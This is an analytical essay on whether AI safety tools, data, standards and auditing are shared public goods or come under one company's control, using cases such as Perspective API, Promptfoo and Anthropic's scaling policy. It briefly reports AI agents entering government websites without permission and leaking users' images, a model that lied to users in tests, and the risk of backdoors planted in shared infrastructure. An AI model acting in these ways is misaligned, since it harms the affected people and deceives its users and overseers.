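# AI safety as a public good or a private advantage: can a shared safety layer stay out of one company's control?

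## What is a shared safety layer, and what would it mean for one company to control it?

A shared safety layer is the safety knowledge, tools, data, standards and auditing that several AI developers use in common. Much of it costs a lot to produce and very little to pass on, so developers who share it can avoid each paying for the same work. But whoever runs the layer also gains power over everyone who relies on it.

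Perspective API is a shared safety layer controlled by one company. It is a free online service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Since 2017, approved users have been able to send it a short text and get back a score from 0 to 1 estimating how "toxic" the text is, which for Jigsaw means roughly rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times and other publishers used it to moderate comments. Some makers of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, used it to remove toxic text from their training data, and some used it to score what their finished models wrote. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported filtering training text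 with it, and Cohere, a Canadian competitor, reported a related method. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two widely used test suites, relied on its scores.

Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time without numbering the versions or keeping a public log of changes. A 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity ranking. A developer could look safer than a competitor one year and worse the next because the grader had changed. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after 31 December 2026, the company took no new requests for access after February, and it will give no direct help with migration. None of this required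 bad intent, and Jigsaw's stated reason for closing the service is that AI has moved on and fewer people want a standalone tool.

### The five parts of the layer

Perspective is software, but the shared safety layer also includes things that are not software. Some parts are much easier for an owner to keep control of than others.

Published knowledge is the hardest part of a safety layer for one company to control. In early evaluations, Jigsaw's researchers found that their model scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity. Once they published the finding, anyone building a filter could check for the same fault, and Jigsaw could not take that knowledge back.

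Software tools need upkeep, so somebody has to decide what goes into the next version. Promptfoo, for example, is a program developers use to attack their own AI applications, so that they can find leaks of private data or ways around the safeguards before outsiders do. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), it began in 2024 as an open-source project, whose code anyone may copy and alter, and on 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy the company behind it.

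A third part is the data on threats and incidents that developers exchange. When one developer learns of a weakness from an attack or a failure, others can check their own systems for it. In November 2026 the Australian government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had infiltrated a government health website. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate. The details of such a case are useful to other developers, but also to attackers. Some safety data is even more sensitive. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests of what a model knows about chemical or nuclear weapons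 involve security information that could leak to a partner. Data of this kind will probably be shared only within a closed group, if at all.

Common standards are written agreements on what counts as doing a job properly. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lists requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Eswatini's standards authority plans to draw on it at an AI safety centre it launched with AICE Africa in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. AICE Africa's chief executive said the centre should reduce Africa's reliance on outside institutions to evaluate AI.

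The last part of the layer is auditing, in which an outside organisation checks a developer's models or practices. An auditor that works for several developers can compare them and reuse its methods. Demand for outside auditing is growing among industry leaders. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

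### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four kinds, based on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can shut people out. In each cell below, the first example comes from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues), and the second applies the same sorting to AI safety.

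| | Easy to shut others out | Hard to shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve; an hour of a safety engineer's time | Common-pool good: fish in the ocean; a published set of test questions, which loses its worth as developers train models on it |
| **One party's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network; a testing service for approved users | Public good: a stable climate; a published research finding |

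Perspective was free to use, but it was still a club good because Jigsaw decided who got access, using criteria that Hartmann and colleagues describe as opaque. The owner of a shared tool may therefore be able to withhold it later even if it is free now.

Three more ideas from economics explain why too little safety work might get done, and why a few organizations might end up controlling a shared version of it.

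An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal between buyer and seller. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can injure a pedestrian who never bought the car. The maker does not bear the full cost of that injury, so it has reason to spend less on prevention than society would want.

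Free riding is benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. If one developer pays for a test that all can use, the others get it for free. If every developer therefore waits for another to pay, the test may never exist. Perspective avoided this problem because a single company paid for it, but that company could also end it.

A network effect makes a system more useful to each user as more people use it. Once well-known benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) relied on Perspective's scores, a researcher who chose another tool could not easily compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues think this effect, more than proven accuracy, may explain how Perspective became the default.

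### What control consists of

Control over a shared system consists of three powers: to exclude users, to set terms, and to change the system. Jigsaw had all three. It approved or refused applicants, and from February 2026 it stopped considering new ones. It made the service free, capped how many requests a user could make, and chose which kinds of toxicity the service would score. It also changed the model when it saw fit, and it decided to close the service.

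A company can direct a safety tool without being able to exclude others from it, as with Promptfoo. Other people already have copies of the open-source program, so a buyer cannot easily exclude anyone from the existing version, and outsiders with enough engineers could develop an independent version, or fork, from the copied code. The buyer would still direct the main version. OpenAI said that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and would keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo said that the tool would continue to support models from many providers. The companies can revise these plans, which matters more than usual here because the deal would give one AI developer ownership of a tool for testing applications built on any developer's model.

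How much the three powers matter depends on how easily users can leave. Economists call what a user must spend or lose in moving to another system the switching cost, and for Perspective it varies enormously. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for a popular forum program, one site owner wrote that he had no other toxicity tool and was advised to use a general-purpose language model instead. On the whole, people in the thread seem to regard switching as a nuisance. A researcher who wants to compare a new model with Perspective scores from 2021 is much worse off, since no other tool will reproduce those scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million text snippets, but these can't be used to score new text.

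People who leave one company's safety service may also end up depending on another's. OpenAI offers its own free moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories of harmful content. The model is offered under a single name, "latest", and may change while the name stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues see this as the same arrangement that made people dependent on Perspective.

A few companies could also hold these powers jointly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan something similar with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body that would set rules for testing and incident reports and decide who qualifies as an auditor, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. No one member could then dictate terms to the other two, but for a competitor outside the group, joint control might be little different from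 control by one company.

A government can also hold them. Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would write safety standards for the most advanced AI into law and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman stresses that the thresholds and other details are still open, but companies operating in the country would have to comply and keep up as the standards change. Companies could still gain control of standards set by a public authority. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator is steered towards the interests of those it regulates. He argues in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. Safety advocates have long answered that smaller models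 carry their own dangers, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Finally, an organization with several kinds of members can hold control. MLCommons is a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes industry, academia and civil society, and it maintains a public safety benchmark with numbered versions. It also maintains Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta started and handed over in 2022. Google could have handed over Perspective in the same way, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to at least release the models and the guidelines behind them.

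### How the question arose

Early writing on the subject was mostly about how to get developers to cooperate at all. In 2019, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies to underinvest in safety, and proposed joint research as one remedy. By 2025, Blomquist and colleagues had extended the discussion from companies to countries and asked which parts of AI safety the world should treat as a public good.

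In September 2026, the leading developers' own plans raised the question of who would be in charge of a shared safety layer. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, in The Information, reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) said the model was the industry-run body that regulates American brokers. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Some governments also want a role in setting standards. Canada, France and four other countries have since joined ten AI companies,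 including OpenAI and Anthropic, in pledging to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody has explained how the pledge would work in practice.

All these plans rest on two claims that need testing. The first is that sharing is efficient. A test built once can serve everybody, but a shared tool also spreads its mistakes. Perspective flagged African-American English too often, so developers who filtered with it removed too much of that language from their training text. If they then graded the finished model with Perspective, the grade could not show what was missing. Sharing also carries security risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure, and that some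 safety techniques also make models more capable. Sharing is efficient only if the work it saves outweighs these problems, which may be true for some parts of the layer and not for others.

The other claim is that developers can share without depending on one company. Dynabench suggests they can. The search for a successor to Perspective is less encouraging. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that both lets users tie a result to a fixed version and states clearly what it measures, and they know of no lasting way to fund one owned by the research community. The claim would be much weaker if shared systems that start out open tend to come under one owner's control, or if hardly anyone relies on the ones that stay open.

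## Is AI safety a public good?

Some parts of AI safety are public goods and others are not, so the case for sharing has to be made part by part.

A published method, such as a way of training models to refuse help with cyberattacks, is close to a public good. A patent or a delay in publishing might temporarily hold back other developers, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread through the field eventually.

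A hosted filter like Perspective, which runs on its owner's computers, is a club good. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes language models in much the same way. One model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, but its owner can cut any of them off. The owner can also make a good less public over time. On the paper's index of how public a model is, which runs up to 1, OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The exact figures depend heavily on the scoring and weighting Zhang and Zhang chose, but the decline is hard to dispute.

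A product's reliability is largely a private good. If a coding assistant rarely deletes its users' files, those users get most of the benefit and will pay more for it, so the developer has an ordinary business reason to make the assistant reliable.

The absence of a catastrophe is a public good. If no AI system helps anyone start a pandemic, everybody benefits, including people who have never used AI and developers who spent nothing on prevention. Nobody can sell this protection to some people and withhold it from the rest. But it may depend on tools that an owner can withhold, such as a hosted filter, which would give that owner control over a small part of everyone's protection.

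### Two arguments that developers will do too little

Askell and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for a company to make safe products are each weaker in AI. Those reasons are that customers pay more for safe products, courts can make the company pay for harm, and regulators can fine it. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI model before they use it. Developers can't foresee all of its failures either, so regulators have little information to act on. Much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the system, such as a defendant who gets an unfair score from a court's risk-scoring software. And a disaster could cost more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst cases.

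Competition then makes things worse. If the first company to release a system gets most of the reward, testing gives rivals time to get ahead. One company cuts its testing to gain a lead, and the others cut theirs to keep up. They finish in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

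An example with invented payoffs shows when a developer has reason to test properly. Two developers each decide whether to test properly or cut corners. If both test properly, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose customers leave a company that cuts corners when a careful rival is available, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. If *p* is the probability that the rival tests properly, the expected payoff is 3*p* for testing properly and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 for cutting corners. Testing properly is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one half.

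Askell and colleagues use the same comparison to identify five things that help:

- more trust that the other company will take care
- a larger reward when both do
- a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival
- a worse result when nobody is careful

Joint safety research could improve several of these at once. For instance, it reduces the resources companies need to develop AI safely, and it lets each company see what the others are working on.

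The paper concedes that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Without that advantage, companies have much less reason to race. Real companies can also be more or less careful, while the model only allows careful or careless. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Drug makers hurry to market too, and safety there has not collapsed. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and customers, which already make drug makers bear more of the cost of failure. It concludes that a collective action problem in AI is "far from a foregone conclusion".

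Probably the most important assumption is that the companies themselves want less risk than they end up with. Askell and colleagues believe many do. If a company is content with its level of risk, the companies have no common problem to solve among themselves, and only customers, courts or governments can change what it does.

In a 2025 paper, Blomquist and colleagues argue that neither markets nor governments acting alone will supply enough protection against harm from AI. The paper's sixteen authors come from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based Concordia AI and several other organisations. Harm from AI can cross borders, so protection against it reaches everyone, whoever pays. A developer therefore bears the full cost of its safety measures but collects only part of the benefit, and it can free-ride on what others spend. As a result, even without a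 race, developers together spend less than they would want to if they could decide jointly. This is a reason for public money and international coordination.

This argument has drawbacks, which the paper acknowledges. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that could do most about it may find it easier to do little. Companies that have to share their results may also invest less, because they pay for work that their rivals get for free. The paper ends with research questions and recommends no particular policy, and not all of its authors agree with every point.

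Free-riding and racing between developers call for different remedies. A free test suite removes the temptation to wait for someone else to build one. It does little about a race, because a developer still loses time by running the tests.

### A test suite that nobody builds

Suppose a test suite that checks whether a model will help with a cyberattack costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they value it at $20 million, twice what it costs. But a developer that builds it alone pays $10 million for something worth $4 million to it, so none of them builds it.

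If all five developers split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But a developer that drops out still gets the suite, so it gains 4 instead of 2. The other four then pay 2.50 each, which is still worth it to them. If a second developer drops out, the remaining three pay about 3.33 each and still come out slightly ahead. If a third dropped out, the last two would have to pay 5 each, which is more than the suite is worth to them, so they would give up. The suite therefore needs three developers to pay, and the other two can use it for free. Every developer would like to be one of those two, so they may argue for a long time over who pays, or hold out too long and get no suite at all.

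Exclusion solves this. If only developers that pay 2 may use the suite, one that stays out gains nothing, so all five have a reason to pay. But this makes the suite a club good, and whoever decides which developers get in holds the power to exclude, which is one of the three powers that make up control.

Now suppose one of the five is much larger, and the suite is worth 12 to it and still 4 to each of the others. The large developer builds the suite alone, because 12 is more than 10, and the others get it free. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged" because at least one member gains enough to pay for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, suggesting that a great power might supply AI safety for its own reasons, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its interests and protect its technological lead.

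Everyone is better off than with no suite, but the large developer also chooses the design. Suppose a different design, at the same price, would cover the other developers' models better. This second design would be worth 10 to the large developer and 5.50 to each of the other four, or 32 in all, compared with 28 for the first. The large developer will still build the first, because it comes out 2 ahead with that design and would only break even with the second. The others could pay it to switch, but it would need at least 2, and none of them gains more than 1.50. At least two would have to agree to pay while the rest benefit for free, which is the original free-rider problem on a smaller scale.

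### Sum, best shot and weakest link

In the example, one suite is enough for everybody, but other parts of safety do not work like that. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that economists usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. He described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the level of the single best effort, and under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the worst. He illustrated the weakest-link rule with an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

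The table shows what five developers would get under each rule if their efforts were 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

| Rule | Protection everyone gets | Parts of AI safety that fit | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | Reports of incidents and attacks | Many developers, each adding something |
| Best shot | 6 | A new training method; a test suite | One party, most likely a large one |
| Weakest link | 1 | Basic safeguards on every model that could help someone build a weapon | Every developer |

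Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety in a similar way. Their best-shot examples are advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended) and in making models robust. Their weakest-link example is basic safety and monitoring in every country where anyone develops or uses AI, since one unsafe project can endanger everyone. They put shared assessment standards under the sum rule because these need broad participation. That seems only partly right. One good draft of a standard may be enough, so writing one is closer to a best shot. Following it is closer to a weakest link, because a single developer that ignores the standard may undo much of its value.

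A single large party is best placed to supply a best-shot good. In the table, the four smaller efforts add up to 7 but contribute nothing under the best-shot rule, so the group would save money by leaving the work to one developer, usually the one with the most engineers and the most to lose from a failure. Once the others expect it to go ahead, they have little reason to try. If no developer is big enough to do the work alone, the good may not be supplied at all. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary sum rule, underprovision tends to be worse for best-shot goods and milder for weakest-link goods. An islander who neglects his stretch of wall floods himself too, so he can't free-ride on his neighbours.

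That milder result may not carry over to AI. It works best when everyone cares about the good to a similar degree, and developers may not. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will settle for weak safeguards, which limits how safe everyone else can be. A large developer can help the others raise their standards or support rules that require them to, but working harder on its own models won't fix the problem.

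The case for a single supplier also has limits. Nobody knows in advance which research project will succeed. If three teams work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. Two of the efforts may look wasteful afterwards, but they raised the chance of success. A second test suite written by different people may also catch what the first one misses. Finally, the best-shot rule applies to making something and doesn't determine who should run it later. Meta, for example, made Dynabench and then handed it over.

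### Objections

A free safety method still costs money to use. A developer has to adapt the method to its own models, check that it works, and perhaps delay a release. If a method is worth 4 to a developer and costs 5 to apply, the developer won't use it, even though someone else has paid for the research. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power and specialists needed for safety work are rival and excludable, like most things companies buy.

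The objection is correct. If a method costs 10 to invent and 3 to apply, sharing it means the second developer pays 3 instead of 13. But sharing can't make a developer apply the method when most of the benefit goes to outsiders. That takes pressure from the law or from customers. So the public-good argument supports funding research and tests jointly, but the argument for making companies use the results depends on externalities.

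Another difficulty is that some safety knowledge also makes models more capable, or shows attackers where safeguards are weak. Blomquist and colleagues call the first problem the "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model works internally may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful and riskier one. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer describes work on capabilities as work on safety. A company could do this within a shared programme to get others to help pay for its products.

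They respond by separating the two kinds of work where possible. They think developers can share monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms without spreading much capability. Research on making advanced systems follow human intentions or making models more reliable is harder to separate. For sensitive material, they suggest using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the general method and withholding the details.

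This reply works, but an intermediary that decides who may see what turns the sensitive part of a public good into a club good. The list of things that are safe to share also looks optimistic in places. For example, a detailed protocol for testing whether a model can help make a weapon may be useful to someone who wants to make one. The most dangerous knowledge is therefore the hardest to share openly, and it is also the most relevant to catastrophe, where the public-good argument is strongest.

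The last and strongest objection is that buyers do pay for some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a mathematical model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies spend money on safety. Competition pushes them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The provider also invests in safety, even though it bears none of the accident costs, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

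Even so, the provider may do too little safety training, because its training helps every agency but it has to bargain with each one separately for a share of the gain. In Tsoy's formulas, when the provider charges a subscription and the agencies also do some safety training of their own, the provider does a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the training that would be best for the industry. φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carry over to the agencies' own tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would be best. The agencies would pay for more as a group, but no agency's separate deal covers what the training is worth to the others. They are in much the same position as the five developers with their test suite.

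Tsoy also finds that a provider with enough customers may invest so much in safety training that those customers stop doing their own. Total safety does not fall, but the whole industry then relies on one company's work.

So buyers can support a good deal of ordinary safety, though perhaps less than they would want. Tsoy's model assumes a single provider and a market that AI does not disrupt, and real markets may behave differently. More importantly, it leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency can pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that can't help a stranger make a weapon, because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

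### How strong is the evidence?

The theory gives good reasons to expect too little spending on safety. Evidence that developers really do spend too little is much thinner.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failure as one of four kinds of difficulty in managing AI risk. The report is the closest thing to an official summary of the subject, and more than 100 experts worked on it, some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties, such as people shown in sexual imagery made without their consent. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one. The law may not correct these incentives, since it is unclear who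 would be liable when a harm involves a model's developer, the builder of an application and a user.

The passage is heavily hedged. Market dynamics "may" set companies' incentives against what is best for society, and careful firms "may" be at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledges more plainly that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the concern rested on economic principles and studies of other fields. It also notes, as a reason for doubt, that a risky release can damage users' trust, so a company that thinks about the long term may invest more in safety than short-term competition would suggest.

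Agreement among so many experts is some evidence, but they mostly agree about the theory. Tsoy's paper is also theoretical, so it does not measure the shortfall either. To do that, a researcher would need to know what each developer spends on safety, how much harm the spending prevents, and who benefits. The 2026 edition notes that developers do not share much of what they know about their systems' safety problems, which makes the harm prevented especially hard to estimate.

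It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that developers underinvest in preventing catastrophic risks, but doubtful that they underinvest in everyday reliability, and nobody can say with confidence how large the shortfall is. Its size affects who controls a shared safety layer. If developers would do most of the necessary work anyway, a shared layer mainly saves them from paying for the same work twice, and they can hold out for an arrangement that no single company runs. If the shortfall is large, they may have to accept whatever terms the one developer big enough to build the layer offers.

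## Why would a company keep its safety work to itself, and why would it give it away?

A developer that finds a way to make its models safer can keep the method secret and sell a better product, or publish it and let its rivals use it for free. A serious argument for secrecy is that customers pay more for a model they can trust, so the developer earns back what it spent and has a reason to fund more research. Rivals that lose customers then have to make their own models safer to catch up. And if every company does its own safety work, there is no common system for one of them to control.

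In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected calls for a coordinated AI slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. His example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. In *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Mathur (2026) reports that he also expects trust and alignment (whether a system does what its users intend) to set competing models apart, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions.

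Anthropic calls its version of the argument a "race to the top". A company shows that it can build leading models while taking safety seriously and makes safety a selling point, which pushes other developers to do the same. The push can also come from regulators, who see what is possible, and from engineers who would rather work somewhere careful. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the idea, notes that Anthropic's chief technology officer has said starting such a race is core to the company's mission. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said that its way of managing risk should be "exportable".

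If rivals don't copy the leader's safety work, only one company gets safer, but once they do, customers have no reason to pay the leader extra. Suppose a safety method costs $20 million to develop and brings in $2.5 million a month in extra profit until rivals match it. It pays for itself after eight months. If rivals catch up after four, the developer has earned only $10 million and would have done better to leave the work to someone else. If they take three years, the developer earns $90 million, but users of other companies' models go without the method for all that time.

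### What has to be true for customers to reward safety

A company that leads on safety needs its advantage to last for a while, even when rivals try to copy it. Askell and colleagues list some ways this can happen. A company can patent its method or keep it secret, customers may find it costly to switch, and an early leader can hire scarce researchers before others do. A reputation for safety may also last longer than the method behind it.

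Buyers also have to be able to tell which models are safer. Waiting to see which ones fail is a poor way to learn about failures that nobody can reverse. Zuckerberg has a partial answer, since he wants more independent evaluators, of more kinds. Buyers can't compare grades that developers give themselves, so competition on safety needs a common outside test, and that test is part of the shared safety layer. Whoever controls it can change which company looks safest, as Jigsaw did when it retrained Perspective.

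Finally, the harm has to fall on the buyer. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, describes incidents in which OpenAI's agents leaked users' images onto other companies' sites and got into government websites in Australia and the United States without permission. Users whose images leak can switch to another company, but people who rely on a government website never chose the agent and have no business to withdraw. The liability Zuckerberg points to is supposed to cover them, but it only works if courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it.

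### Does safety win customers?

Commercial pressure probably does push companies to fix ordinary reliability problems. *Don't rely on a race to the top* concedes that when models are unreliable, customers get upset and developers hurry to fix them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with untrustworthy behaviour that neither wanted, and a fix by one would put pressure on the other. In September 2026, according to Fladgate, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests. Zuckerberg's argument predicts this kind of decision. The cancellation may not have cost OpenAI much, though, since the model was an update to one it had released earlier that month.

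Evidence that customers pay for anything beyond reliability is weak. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But people may have liked the stand more than they cared about the model's safety, and downloading an app is not paying for it. Fortune reported projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, even though its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it focused too much on commercial products. So a focus on safety doesn't rule out commercial success, but it's harder to tell whether it contributes, because Anthropic's models may sell for other reasons. A good test would compare sales of similar models before and after customers learned how safe each one was, and none of these cases comes close.

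### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's conduct is probably the best evidence of how competition affects precautions against catastrophe. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

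On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

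Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, for now meaning ones that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
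- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is where a race would do the most damage. The policy resembles the earlier example with two developers, in which testing properly is worthwhile only if the rival is likely to do the same. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it. This promise puts a race to the top in writing but leaves out the strongest incentive. The commitments about competitors were still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

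The change may reveal less than it seems to. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast. A company that wanted to loosen its rules for other reasons could give the same explanation, and Enterprise AI World's headline mentions threats from the Defense Department at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If he is right, the old pledge was weaker than it looked, but the evidence about incentives is stronger, because even a company that wanted a reputation for safety kept the option to revise its commitments in case its rivals were less careful.

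Customers don't seem to have punished the company for the decision, at least at first. Its app rose in the App Store within about a week.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long called for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic did support one such law, California's SB 53, though it requires much less than a pause. According to a statement by Amodei, the law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

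Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a coordinated slowdown fails if one party doesn't comply. Meta had just caught up with the leading developers and had refused to take part. Its refusal does not show that its safeguards are weak. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals depends on the rivals' safeguards, so it could still apply if Meta never agreed to coordinate.

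### Why companies give safety work away

Secrecy is worth less when a method is easy to copy. In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose out to imitators. EMI, for instance, invented the CT scanner and was out of the business within about a decade. Teece's explanation starts with appropriability, the share of an invention's profit that its inventor can keep. This depends on legal protection and on how hard the invention is to copy. When copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as the factories, distribution and customer support needed to make and sell the invention.

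A large developer can give away a safety method and make its money from its model. Others can copy the published method, but they can't easily copy the computing power, the finished model and the sales force that go with it. OpenAI, for example, can keep Promptfoo free if the tool brings businesses to its Frontier platform. A small company with nothing to sell except a safety tool has no second source of income, so it may be better off selling itself to a company that has one. Free safety tools may therefore tend to end up with large developers, even if nobody sets out to control the tools.

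Publishing also builds a company's reputation, which secret work can't do. Anthropic writes that it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" that it puts safety first, partly so that other companies can respond in kind. Publishing probably helps with recruitment too, since researchers like getting credit for their work. Askell and colleagues also note that technology company employees have shown they care about the social effects of what they build.

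Influence over rules may be worth even more. GovAI observes that safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic published became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is a success for the race to the top, because competitors now have legal duties modelled on what a few companies did voluntarily. It also benefits those companies, because they have little to change when their existing practice becomes the legal standard, while their competitors may have to change a lot.

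A developer also gains directly when its rivals are safer, because one company's accident can bring strict regulation on all of them. Some of the people involved simply want to prevent harm. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to see how bad things could get. They don't believe the assumption is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

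### What developers publish and what they hold back

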